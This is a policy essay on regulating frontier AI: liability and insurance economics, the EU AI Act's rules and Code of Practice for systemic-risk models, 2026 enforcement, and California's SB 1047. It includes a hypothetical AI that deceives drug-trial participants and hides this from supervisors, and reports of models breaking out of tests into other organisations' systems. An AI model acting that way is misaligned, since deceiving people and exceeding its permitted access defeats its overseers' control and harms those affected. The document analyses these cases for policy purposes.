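A hypothetical example shows how much a firm's limited assets can weaken its incentive to reduce risk. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the firm can lose at most $50 billion, so it expects to pay at most $50 million a year. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would be worthwhile for society, because it prevents an expected $2.5 billion in harm each year. But it would save the firm at most $25 million a year, leaving the firm at least $975 million worse off.

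In general, let a precaution cost C and cut the risk by a fraction r, and let p be the yearly probability of the disaster, H the harm and A the firm's assets. If H is larger than A:

Society gains if r × p × H > C

The firm gains if r × p × A > C

Everything in the example except p can stay fixed while the conclusion changes:

| Yearly probability | Society saves | The firm saves | Is $1 billion worth spending? |
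| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | $125 billion | $1.25 billion | Yes, for both |
| 1 in 100 | $25 billion | $250 million | For society only |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2.5 billion | $25 million | For society only |
| 1 in 10,000 | $250 million | $2.5 million | No, for neither |

The argument for a duty works only if the probability is between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 25. The firm will buy the precaution without a law if the probability is higher, and a law requiring it wastes money if the probability is lower. The upper limit is a hundred times the lower because the harm is a hundred times the firm's worth. The range is narrower for a richer firm. One worth $1 trillion would buy the precaution at 1 in 500 but would still refuse at 1 in 1,000.

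This arithmetic assumes that companies care only about money they could lose. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that their inability to pay for an accident is the main problem. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, and concludes that the race for market share may distort decisions at least as much. If so, a duty matters mainly because it binds every competitor, and a government that binds only its own companies gets less of the benefit.

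### Unreliable probabilities

The conclusion depends on p, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can estimate p for human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid from physics and from thousands of small impacts, but AI has no equivalent theory, so estimates of p rest on personal judgment.

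Personal judgments of the risk differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament that began in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more. Spread evenly over 78 years, 12 per cent is about 1 in 650 a year and 0.38 per cent is about 1 in 20,000. The break-even point in the example above, 1 in 2,500, lies between them. Extinction from any AI is not the same as one firm's $5 trillion accident, but the comparison shows how easily informed people could disagree about whether a duty is worth its cost.

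Track records don't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a number below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores which is better. They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would oppose limits on AI development and support only policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

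One reader replied under the essay that someone who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions are necessary or that they are unnecessary. The essay says they are unnecessary. Weil similarly argues that any programme to reduce AI risk relies on an estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. A decision to do nothing also relies on such an estimate.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, offers a more exact way to describe ignorance. A die might have three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. The evidence for rolling a star supports a belief of only 1 in 6, but because only two faces are certainly blank, the plausibility of a star is 4 in 6. The gap between the two numbers is ignorance. A forecaster who gives a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe may have strong evidence that it is unlikely, or hardly any evidence at all, and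 the single number does not show which. Lohn would have policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for a disaster and how strong it is against one.

If there is little evidence either way, the natural first step is to gather information. Cheap duties can also be justified with less confidence in the risk. Suppose that reporting and audits cost the firm in the example $10 million a year and reduce its risk by only a twentieth. They would be worth having at any probability of catastrophe above 1 in 25,000. The objection is therefore much stronger against a ban or a licence than against a duty to disclose, which may help with ordinary harms even if no catastrophe is coming.

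Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harmful uses of AI instead of trying to keep dangerous models from existing. For example, DNA synthesis companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and software makers can fix flaws faster. Anderljung and colleagues also support such measures. But Bengio and colleagues expect capable systems to get around human-made defences eventually, and AI-run defences require an AI that its operators can trust. Resilience also depends on knowing what to prepare for, and AI developers hold much of that knowledge.

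### Licensing and incumbents

A start-up may not be able to afford the lawyers, evaluators and year's delay that a large company can. An agency that relies on industry for its expertise may also come to share the industry's interests, which is known as regulatory capture. It is natural to suspect this when a leading company's chief executive asks for licences and its employees help write the proposal.

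Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, that governments could abuse their control over development, and that early rules could harden before anyone understood the technology. They propose exempting low-risk models, subsidising small firms' compliance costs, hiring independent experts, and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. A threshold based on training compute also helps, since anyone who can pay for a training run above it can probably pay for an audit.

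These remedies are reasonable, but they depend on an independent regulator whose existence is in doubt. Nuclear power is a discouraging precedent. Weil believes that US safety rules almost entirely stifled its development, although it has proved much safer than coal. On the other hand, Altman had turned against government approval of new models by 2025. A company's interests can change, so this proves little about regulatory capture in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the objection, that licensing mainly protects companies like OpenAI.

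The objection also has less force against weaker duties. A requirement to report incidents doesn't keep any competitor out, although mandatory audits could if only a few firms were able to perform them and charged high prices as a result.

### Liability and insurance as alternatives

Some people would let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for the damage they cause. Tort liability, which lets injured people sue for compensation, is America's current default for governing frontier AI, according to Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Usually the victim must show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was.

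Weil prefers strict liability because courts don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field, and because developers have a reason to invent new precautions instead of copying established ones. New precautions matter because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so a regulator can't simply specify what developers should do. A jury would also judge the risk after a real failure, when it has more information than a regulator had beforehand.

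The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply strict liability to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It would cover harm involving at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to smaller businesses, and a developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Victims would no longer have to prove what happened inside a laboratory. But strict liability doesn't increase the amount a firm can pay, so the $50 billion firm would still expect to pay at most $50 million for its $5 trillion risk.

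Weil would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial recruits 100 people by deceiving them, hides this from its supervisors, and causes each participant $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion. The developer would pay that amount in punitive damages, which comes to a further $20 million for each participant.

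The $50 billion firm could afford the corresponding award of $5 billion, and would then have good reason to buy the $1 billion precaution. But this works only if a smaller failure comes first and reaches court. If that happens for one risky deployment in ten, the precaution saves the firm an expected $250 million, less than its price, so the firm will again refuse to buy it. Weil concedes that the method works poorly if such smaller failures are unlikely. US courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the ordinary damages. In the drug trial the multiple is 200. Weil thinks that state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

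Insurance would give insurers a financial stake in developers' safety. Weil wants developers to carry cover that rises with the dangerous capabilities of their models. They could not deploy a model unless they bought this cover or showed that they had enough capital of their own. Weil admits that this is partly regulation, and it resembles a licence granted by an insurer. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. For the firm in the example, that would raise the money available to victims from 1 per cent of the harm to 1.4 per cent. The greater benefit would come from the insurer's power to inspect, set conditions and refuse cover. Trout proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialised insurer jointly owned by a few large developers.

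Nuclear power has had a similar arrangement since 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act required operators to buy insurance and capped their liability. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap speeds up compensation without making an accident any smaller. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argued that developers should bear more of the liability as models become more autonomous, because the businesses that operate the models can then do less to prevent harm. Trout later changed views about the main distortion.

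Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, gave liability a smaller role, which Weil sums up as filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan had become more critical by 2026, when *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* called some effects of liability "actively perverse", given how heavily society relies on developers to discover the risks. A company that fears being sued over risks it knew about has a reason not to look for them. A duty to test and report removes that choice, which is a strong argument against relying on liability alone.

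The two approaches can also support each other. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio, although most tugboats had none. US courts consider what is reasonable as well as what is customary, so a published safety standard can influence a negligence case even if no statute makes it binding.

### The evidence dilemma

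Lawmakers who act early may write rules for the wrong danger, but if they wait for proof, it may come in the form of a disaster. Policy researchers call this the evidence dilemma. Even Narayanan and Kapoor grant that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. Bengio and colleagues think being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon, and they note that governments took decades to confront climate change.

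The strength of that argument depends on what a government does early. Lawmakers can repeal a reporting rule that turns out to be useless, with only some staff time lost. A ban on a class of models could delay medicines and other benefits for years, and the public might never learn what it had missed. Acting too late can also do permanent harm, since nobody can recall stolen weights or undo a pandemic. The quick end of Biden's executive order suggests that the fear of bad early rules lasting forever is somewhat exaggerated, though a statute is harder to remove.

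The most promising approach is to tie duties to particular capabilities. A legislature can settle the procedure, hire the staff and give the agency its powers now, but have the strictest requirements take effect only when tests show that a model needs them. The weakness is that those requirements won't take effect if the tests miss a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues therefore want large safety margins, so some requirements would apply to models that turn out to be harmless.

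### If extinction is unlikely

The arithmetic above does not depend on a risk of extinction. A reader who considers extinction far-fetched can use a lower figure for H and see which duties remain worthwhile.

If the damage is $1 trillion, perhaps from a severe pandemic, the $50 billion firm still can't pay for it. The $1 billion precaution is now worth requiring only if the probability of harm is at least 1 in 500, so it is not justified at 1 in 1,000. At that probability, the $10 million package of reporting and audits is still worth five times its cost. If the damage is $50 billion, the firm can just cover it, and the argument from inability to pay no longer applies. Liability and insurance can then do much more to control the risk, provided that victims can find out what happened. Hidden information and competition are still reasons to require capability evaluations, incident reports,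 outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. The case for security against theft also remains, because a stolen model could help with a large cyberattack.

Bengio and colleagues' heavier demands depend more on long-term risk. Spending a third of all AI research money on safety, or standing ready to halt development, is much easier to justify if the alternative might be an irreversible loss of control. Licensing every frontier model is also hard to defend on smaller risks alone. But someone who worries about pandemics and dismisses extinction could still want a government to block the release of a model that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture.

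## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk

Several of these duties are already law in the European Union. Under the AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard the models against theft. Developers don't need a licence, but since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine them or make them withdraw a model.

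### From uses to models

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. The draft would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for high-risk ones such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. A model with thousands of possible uses had no obvious place in this scheme. The Mozilla Foundation complained that the draft effectively exempted developers of such models from several requirements. A small company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model could then have been responsible for defects it could not fix.

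In 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added wording on general-purpose AI, but the rules still depended on how the technology was used. The new wording covered cases where the technology "gets integrated into another system which may become high-risk", as Tech Policy Press reported in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*.

Two groups with very different worries asked for more regulation. In April 2023, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published the brief *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* with Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna and others. They argued that general-purpose models had already caused wide-ranging harm and that products built on them inherit their defects. They wanted rules for the whole life of a model, including its development, and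 didn't want developers to escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer. Fifty-seven institutions and individuals signed the brief.

The Future of Life Institute (2023), which had organised the pause letter, was more concerned with what models might soon do. It wanted the law to cover not just ChatGPT but also systems that can act, for example by creating dangerous chemicals, or plan over longer periods. It also asked for a definition broad enough to include threats to elections and global security.

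These groups were not allies. Gebru and her co-authors had publicly criticised the pause letter that spring for dwelling on hypothetical dangers while AI was harming people already. But both camps wanted a broad definition and duties on the original developer. Their reasons lead to somewhat different laws, since AI Now's argument applies to a small, biased image generator as much as to GPT-4, while the institute's concern about global security applies mainly to the strongest models. The European Parliament took up the common demand in June 2023, when it voted for duties on all providers of foundation models. ("Provider" is the Act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market.)

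### The objection of France, Germany and Italy

By autumn Parliament and the Council were negotiating a tiered approach, with stricter requirements for more powerful models. In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their change of course to pressure from domestic AI companies, and thought the change could jeopardise the entire Act. The best-known of these companies were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both of which were developing foundation models.

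The three governments proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions, according to Euractiv (2023). Companies would publish data sheets with technical information on their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that the governments wanted legislators to focus on AI systems and their uses rather than the models. Christina Montgomery of IBM had asked the US Senate for much the same thing in May.

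The Commission then offered a weaker text that kept the tiers, and negotiators reached a deal on the whole Act in December 2023. The three governments got a code, but it serves a different purpose from the one they had wanted. A company may follow it to show that it is meeting its legal duties, which apply whether or not it signs. The threshold for the stricter tier was also high enough to spare most European developers at the time. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission estimated that training a model at that threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and said only a handful of companies made such models.

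### Which models the stricter tier covers

A model belongs to the stricter tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51 of the Act (European Commission consolidated text), a model is presumed to have high impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The example run described earlier, on 50,000 chips for eight weeks, would pass that threshold on its fifth day.

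The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that the model will pass it, which may be before training starts. Under Article 52, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the stricter tier. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Its criteria include the size of the model and the number of business users. Six months after designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but it must give new reasons.

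Anderljung and colleagues worried that better algorithms would let dangerous models fall below a fixed compute threshold. The Commission's power to designate models helps with that. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold also covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Grok 4's training used about fifty times the threshold. The Commission can change the figure, but it was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

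Systemic risk is harder to define precisely. Under the Act, it must be specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that use the models. The market impact can result from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, gives examples that include help with building weapons, attacks on infrastructure, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, and a chain reaction that affects "an entire city".

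The warnings of 2023 clearly influenced this list. The drafters attributed part of it to "international approaches" and copied the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control word for word. The EU reached its deal five weeks after the Bletchley summit. Like the declaration and Biden's order, the list does not mention extinction, and it puts the concerns of AI Now's brief in the same sentence as those of the Future of Life Institute.

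### The duties

Some duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, even if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. A provider that releases a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

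Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

1. The provider evaluates the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming).
2. It assesses and mitigates systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use.
3. It keeps track of serious incidents and reports them, with possible remedies, "without undue delay".
4. It gives the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattacks.

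The Act differs most from Biden's order in its second duty. The order required developers only to report, while the Act also requires them to reduce the risk. But Article 55 doesn't set a level at which a risk becomes too high or specify how developers should test for risks. Legislators left both questions to a code of practice.

A company that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and one that doesn't must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Following the code has a weaker legal effect than following a formal European technical standard, since a company that followed such a standard would be presumed to comply.

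### How the Code of Practice works

Independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, in working groups that took comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both warnings of 2023, was one of the chairs responsible for safety. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties of all providers, while the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk.

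A developer that signs this chapter first writes a safety framework, as California, New York and Illinois now also require. It then applies the framework to each model:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer compiles a list of possible systemic risks from the model's abilities, tendencies and likely uses, and adds four risks that the Code names.
2. **Analyse them.** For each risk, it collects outside information, tests the model, works out scenarios in which harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be.
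3. **Compare them with a limit.** It will already have defined tiers of risk, normally in terms of capabilities, and decided which tiers are acceptable. It adds a safety margin because tests can miss things.
4. **Decide whether to proceed.** If the risks are acceptable, the developer may continue with development, release or use. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back.
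5. **Report to the AI Office.** The developer explains its reasoning in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Suppose tests show that a model can correct a novice's mistakes in one difficult step of growing a dangerous virus. The developer might have defined a tier for models that give novices substantial help with the whole process, and judged that tier unacceptable without safeguards. It would have to estimate how close the model is to that tier, allow for what the testers may have missed, and perhaps remove some virology papers from the training data or block certain requests. It would then repeat the tests with the safeguards in place, and assess the model again if, say, users found a way around the block.

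The strongest part is the signatories' commitment, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), to base "go/no-go decisions" for development, release and use on whether systemic risks are acceptable. Signatories must also assign responsibility for each risk within the company. Separate security measures must protect the model from unauthorised access and theft throughout its life, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

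This resembles the promise that sixteen companies made in Seoul and shares its main weakness, which is that developers still define their own tiers. But the AI Office sees their reasoning and can dispute it. A company that sets its limit absurdly high now has to defend that choice to a regulator that can fine it.

### The four named risks and fundamental rights

The four risks that every signatory must analyse are:

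- **chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons**, including easier access to them for people without expertise;
- **loss of control** of a model;
- **cyber offence**, meaning help with large, sophisticated attacks;
- **harmful manipulation** of large populations or important decision-makers.

The first draft, of November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the drafters "seesawed" over the list. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed discrimination among the risks that companies could consider but did not have to. Brando Benifei and other members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that the drafters were rewriting a law legislators had already agreed.

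The final version puts fundamental rights in one appendix and the four named risks in another. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that fundamental rights are among the broad types of risk that a developer must consider when it compiles its own list. A developer must therefore consider discrimination, but it can skip the full analysis if it concludes that its model creates no systemic risk of that kind. It must always carry out the full analysis for biological weapons, which fall under the named risks.

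In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, the AI company Hugging Face had warned that developers would put significant effort into the named categories and too little into risks "more grounded in recent evidence." Bias in hiring tools is an example, because researchers could already measure it in 2024, while most evidence on loss of control came from laboratory tests.

In the drafters' defense, small models can discriminate too, so discrimination is not obviously "specific to" high-impact capabilities, as the definition of systemic risk requires. Discrimination also depends heavily on what an employer or a bank does with a model, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses like these. This defense was reasonable in July 2025, when the high-risk rules were due to apply a year later, but it is much weaker now that the EU has postponed them.

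### Outside evaluation and incident reports

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't require outside evaluation. The third draft of the Code would have required outside assessment before release, with some exceptions. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, called such assessments burdensome. The case for them is that companies largely check their own safety claims, a problem Kierans and colleagues described.

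The final text keeps the requirement for outside evaluation but allows two exceptions. A developer can skip the evaluation if the model is similar to, or no riskier than, one it has already shown to be safe. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days. A developer that finds no evaluators must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

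The second exception could become important, since few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks. But the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It adopted the procedure in an implementing act that took effect on 10 August 2026, which the Future of Life Institute describes in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

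The Code also turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | First report within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

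The law firm BCLP considers the first two the most urgent. The order seems to reflect how fast the damage can spread, since a failing power grid or a stolen model may threaten far more people a day later. The developer updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. This part of the Code does cover fundamental rights, so a developer may have to report a discrimination case that it never listed as a systemic risk.

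### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the whole Code by August 2025. So had Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the companies whose interests had figured in the French and German resistance. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised the rest, especially the copyright chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer had signed.

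Companies that did not sign the full code still have the duties in Articles 53 and 55. By refusing to sign, Meta gave up the most convenient way to prove compliance. xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk but rejected those on documentation and copyright. This is weak evidence that the safety commitments were not what troubled companies most, though xAI may have accepted the safety chapter because it resembled what the company was already preparing to publish.

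### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. The Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model, require safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it will use the formal powers if those talks are not enough.

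The staff for this work is small. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

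The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it asked providers about the basic duties and asked those whose models had systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models.

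The regulator's first difficult case began before it had these powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations (a later section describes the incidents). Benifei complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from "a company blog post", Gao (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If the regulator doesn't hear of such a breach first, despite a five-day reporting deadline, either the developer has missed the deadline or the incident falls outside the rules.

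The Commission's language became tougher over the autumn. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

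Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson for the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. By 6 December the Commission had announced no fines or recalls under these rules.

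It is uncertain whether the Act applies to these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the AI Office has jurisdiction. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. The exemption and Article 55 are hard to reconcile unless the exemption protects only models that never reach the market, or "development" in Article 55 refers only to further work on models already on the market.

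If the lawyers are right, a developer could have a legal duty to prevent loss of control after it releases a model, but not during the earlier tests in which its most capable and least familiar models first run. Companies also use some models internally for months before release.

### The Digital Omnibus

While the AI Office was preparing to enforce the model rules, the EU was delaying the rules on high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify EU technology law. The technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were late, and businesses had been asking for more time. The final amendment took effect in July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

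The rules for AI used in hiring, credit, education, public benefits and policing will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The first date is sixteen months later than planned. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias and make human oversight possible. AI Now's brief was concerned about many of the people these rules should protect.

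The same amendment banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. The main targets are "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. The ban followed an uproar in January 2026 over users who made sexualised images of women and children with Grok, xAI's chatbot. It has applied since 2 December 2026, regardless of how much compute went into the model.

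Since August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to label deepfakes. Older bans on practices such as social scoring remain in force. The EU therefore regulates some present harms alongside systemic risk. It has acted against sexual deepfakes and undisclosed AI but left discrimination in important decisions until later.

According to Lawfare, the postponement doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The rules for these models had two practical advantages over those for high-risk systems. Developers could rely on a finished Code, while the standards for high-risk systems were still missing. A single office in Brussels also enforces the general-purpose rules, whereas the high-risk rules depend largely on national authorities. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact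 point, although each should have named one by August 2025, according to Gao. These differences can explain the timetable even if catastrophic risk did not push discrimination off the agenda.

Even so, the delay undermines part of the reason the drafters could leave discrimination off the Code's list of named risks, which was that the Act dealt with it elsewhere. Until December 2027, a job applicant unfairly rejected by an AI tool will have to rely on older equality and data protection laws, under which it can be very hard to find out how the tool reached its result.

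## California's vetoed bill of 2024, SB 1047

In 2024, California came close to enacting a law that went further in several respects than the AI Act the EU adopted that year. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Experts interviewed for *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, said that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have thought the bill too burdensome at the time.

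### Which models and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's executive order, with computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

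The cost condition made coverage depend on the hourly price of chips. The example run described earlier takes about 67 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $135 million, and the bill would have covered the model. At $1.40 an hour, it would cost about $94 million, and the bill would not have covered it.

Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

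- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if its conduct would be a crime such as one requiring intent or gross negligence in a person;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

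The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as mass casualties. Harm did not count as critical harm if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Discrimination by a hiring tool, or a scam that cost a pensioner $5,000, was far outside the definition.

### What developers would have had to do

The central duty was to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would use and the conditions for shutting the model down.

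A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not go ahead. These duties clearly applied to a model that a company used only internally, whereas it is still uncertain whether the duties in the EU's Act do.

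Under SB 1047, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the attorney general. The bill would also have given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and barred them from punishing employees who took safety concerns to the state. It would not have required an official to approve models.

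The bill also placed duties on operators of large computing clusters, which it defined by the same capacity as Biden's order. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing power for. The operator also had to be able to shut down whatever the customer was running.

The bill would have let the attorney general sue for damages and seek an injunction. Civil penalties would have applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent after that, or $13.5 million and about $40 million for the $135 million run. These sums are small for a company worth $50 billion, so most of the deterrent lay in damages and injunctions.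 In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how its protocol compared with those of its rivals, but a developer could not have escaped liability just because its rivals were equally careless.

### The August amendments

This was a milder bill than the one Wiener had been defending until mid-August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors. The main ones were:

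| Subject | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | Reasonable care |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, under a nine-member board |
| Penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or imminent risk |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Court orders | The bill named shutdown and deletion of a model | Ordinary injunctions |
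| Fine-tuning | A compute threshold | The same, plus a fixed $10 million minimum |
| Prices | Developers and cloud companies had to publish uniform prices | No such duty |
| Protocols and audit reports | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions |

The last change made the bill stricter in one respect, because the public could now read what developers had promised.

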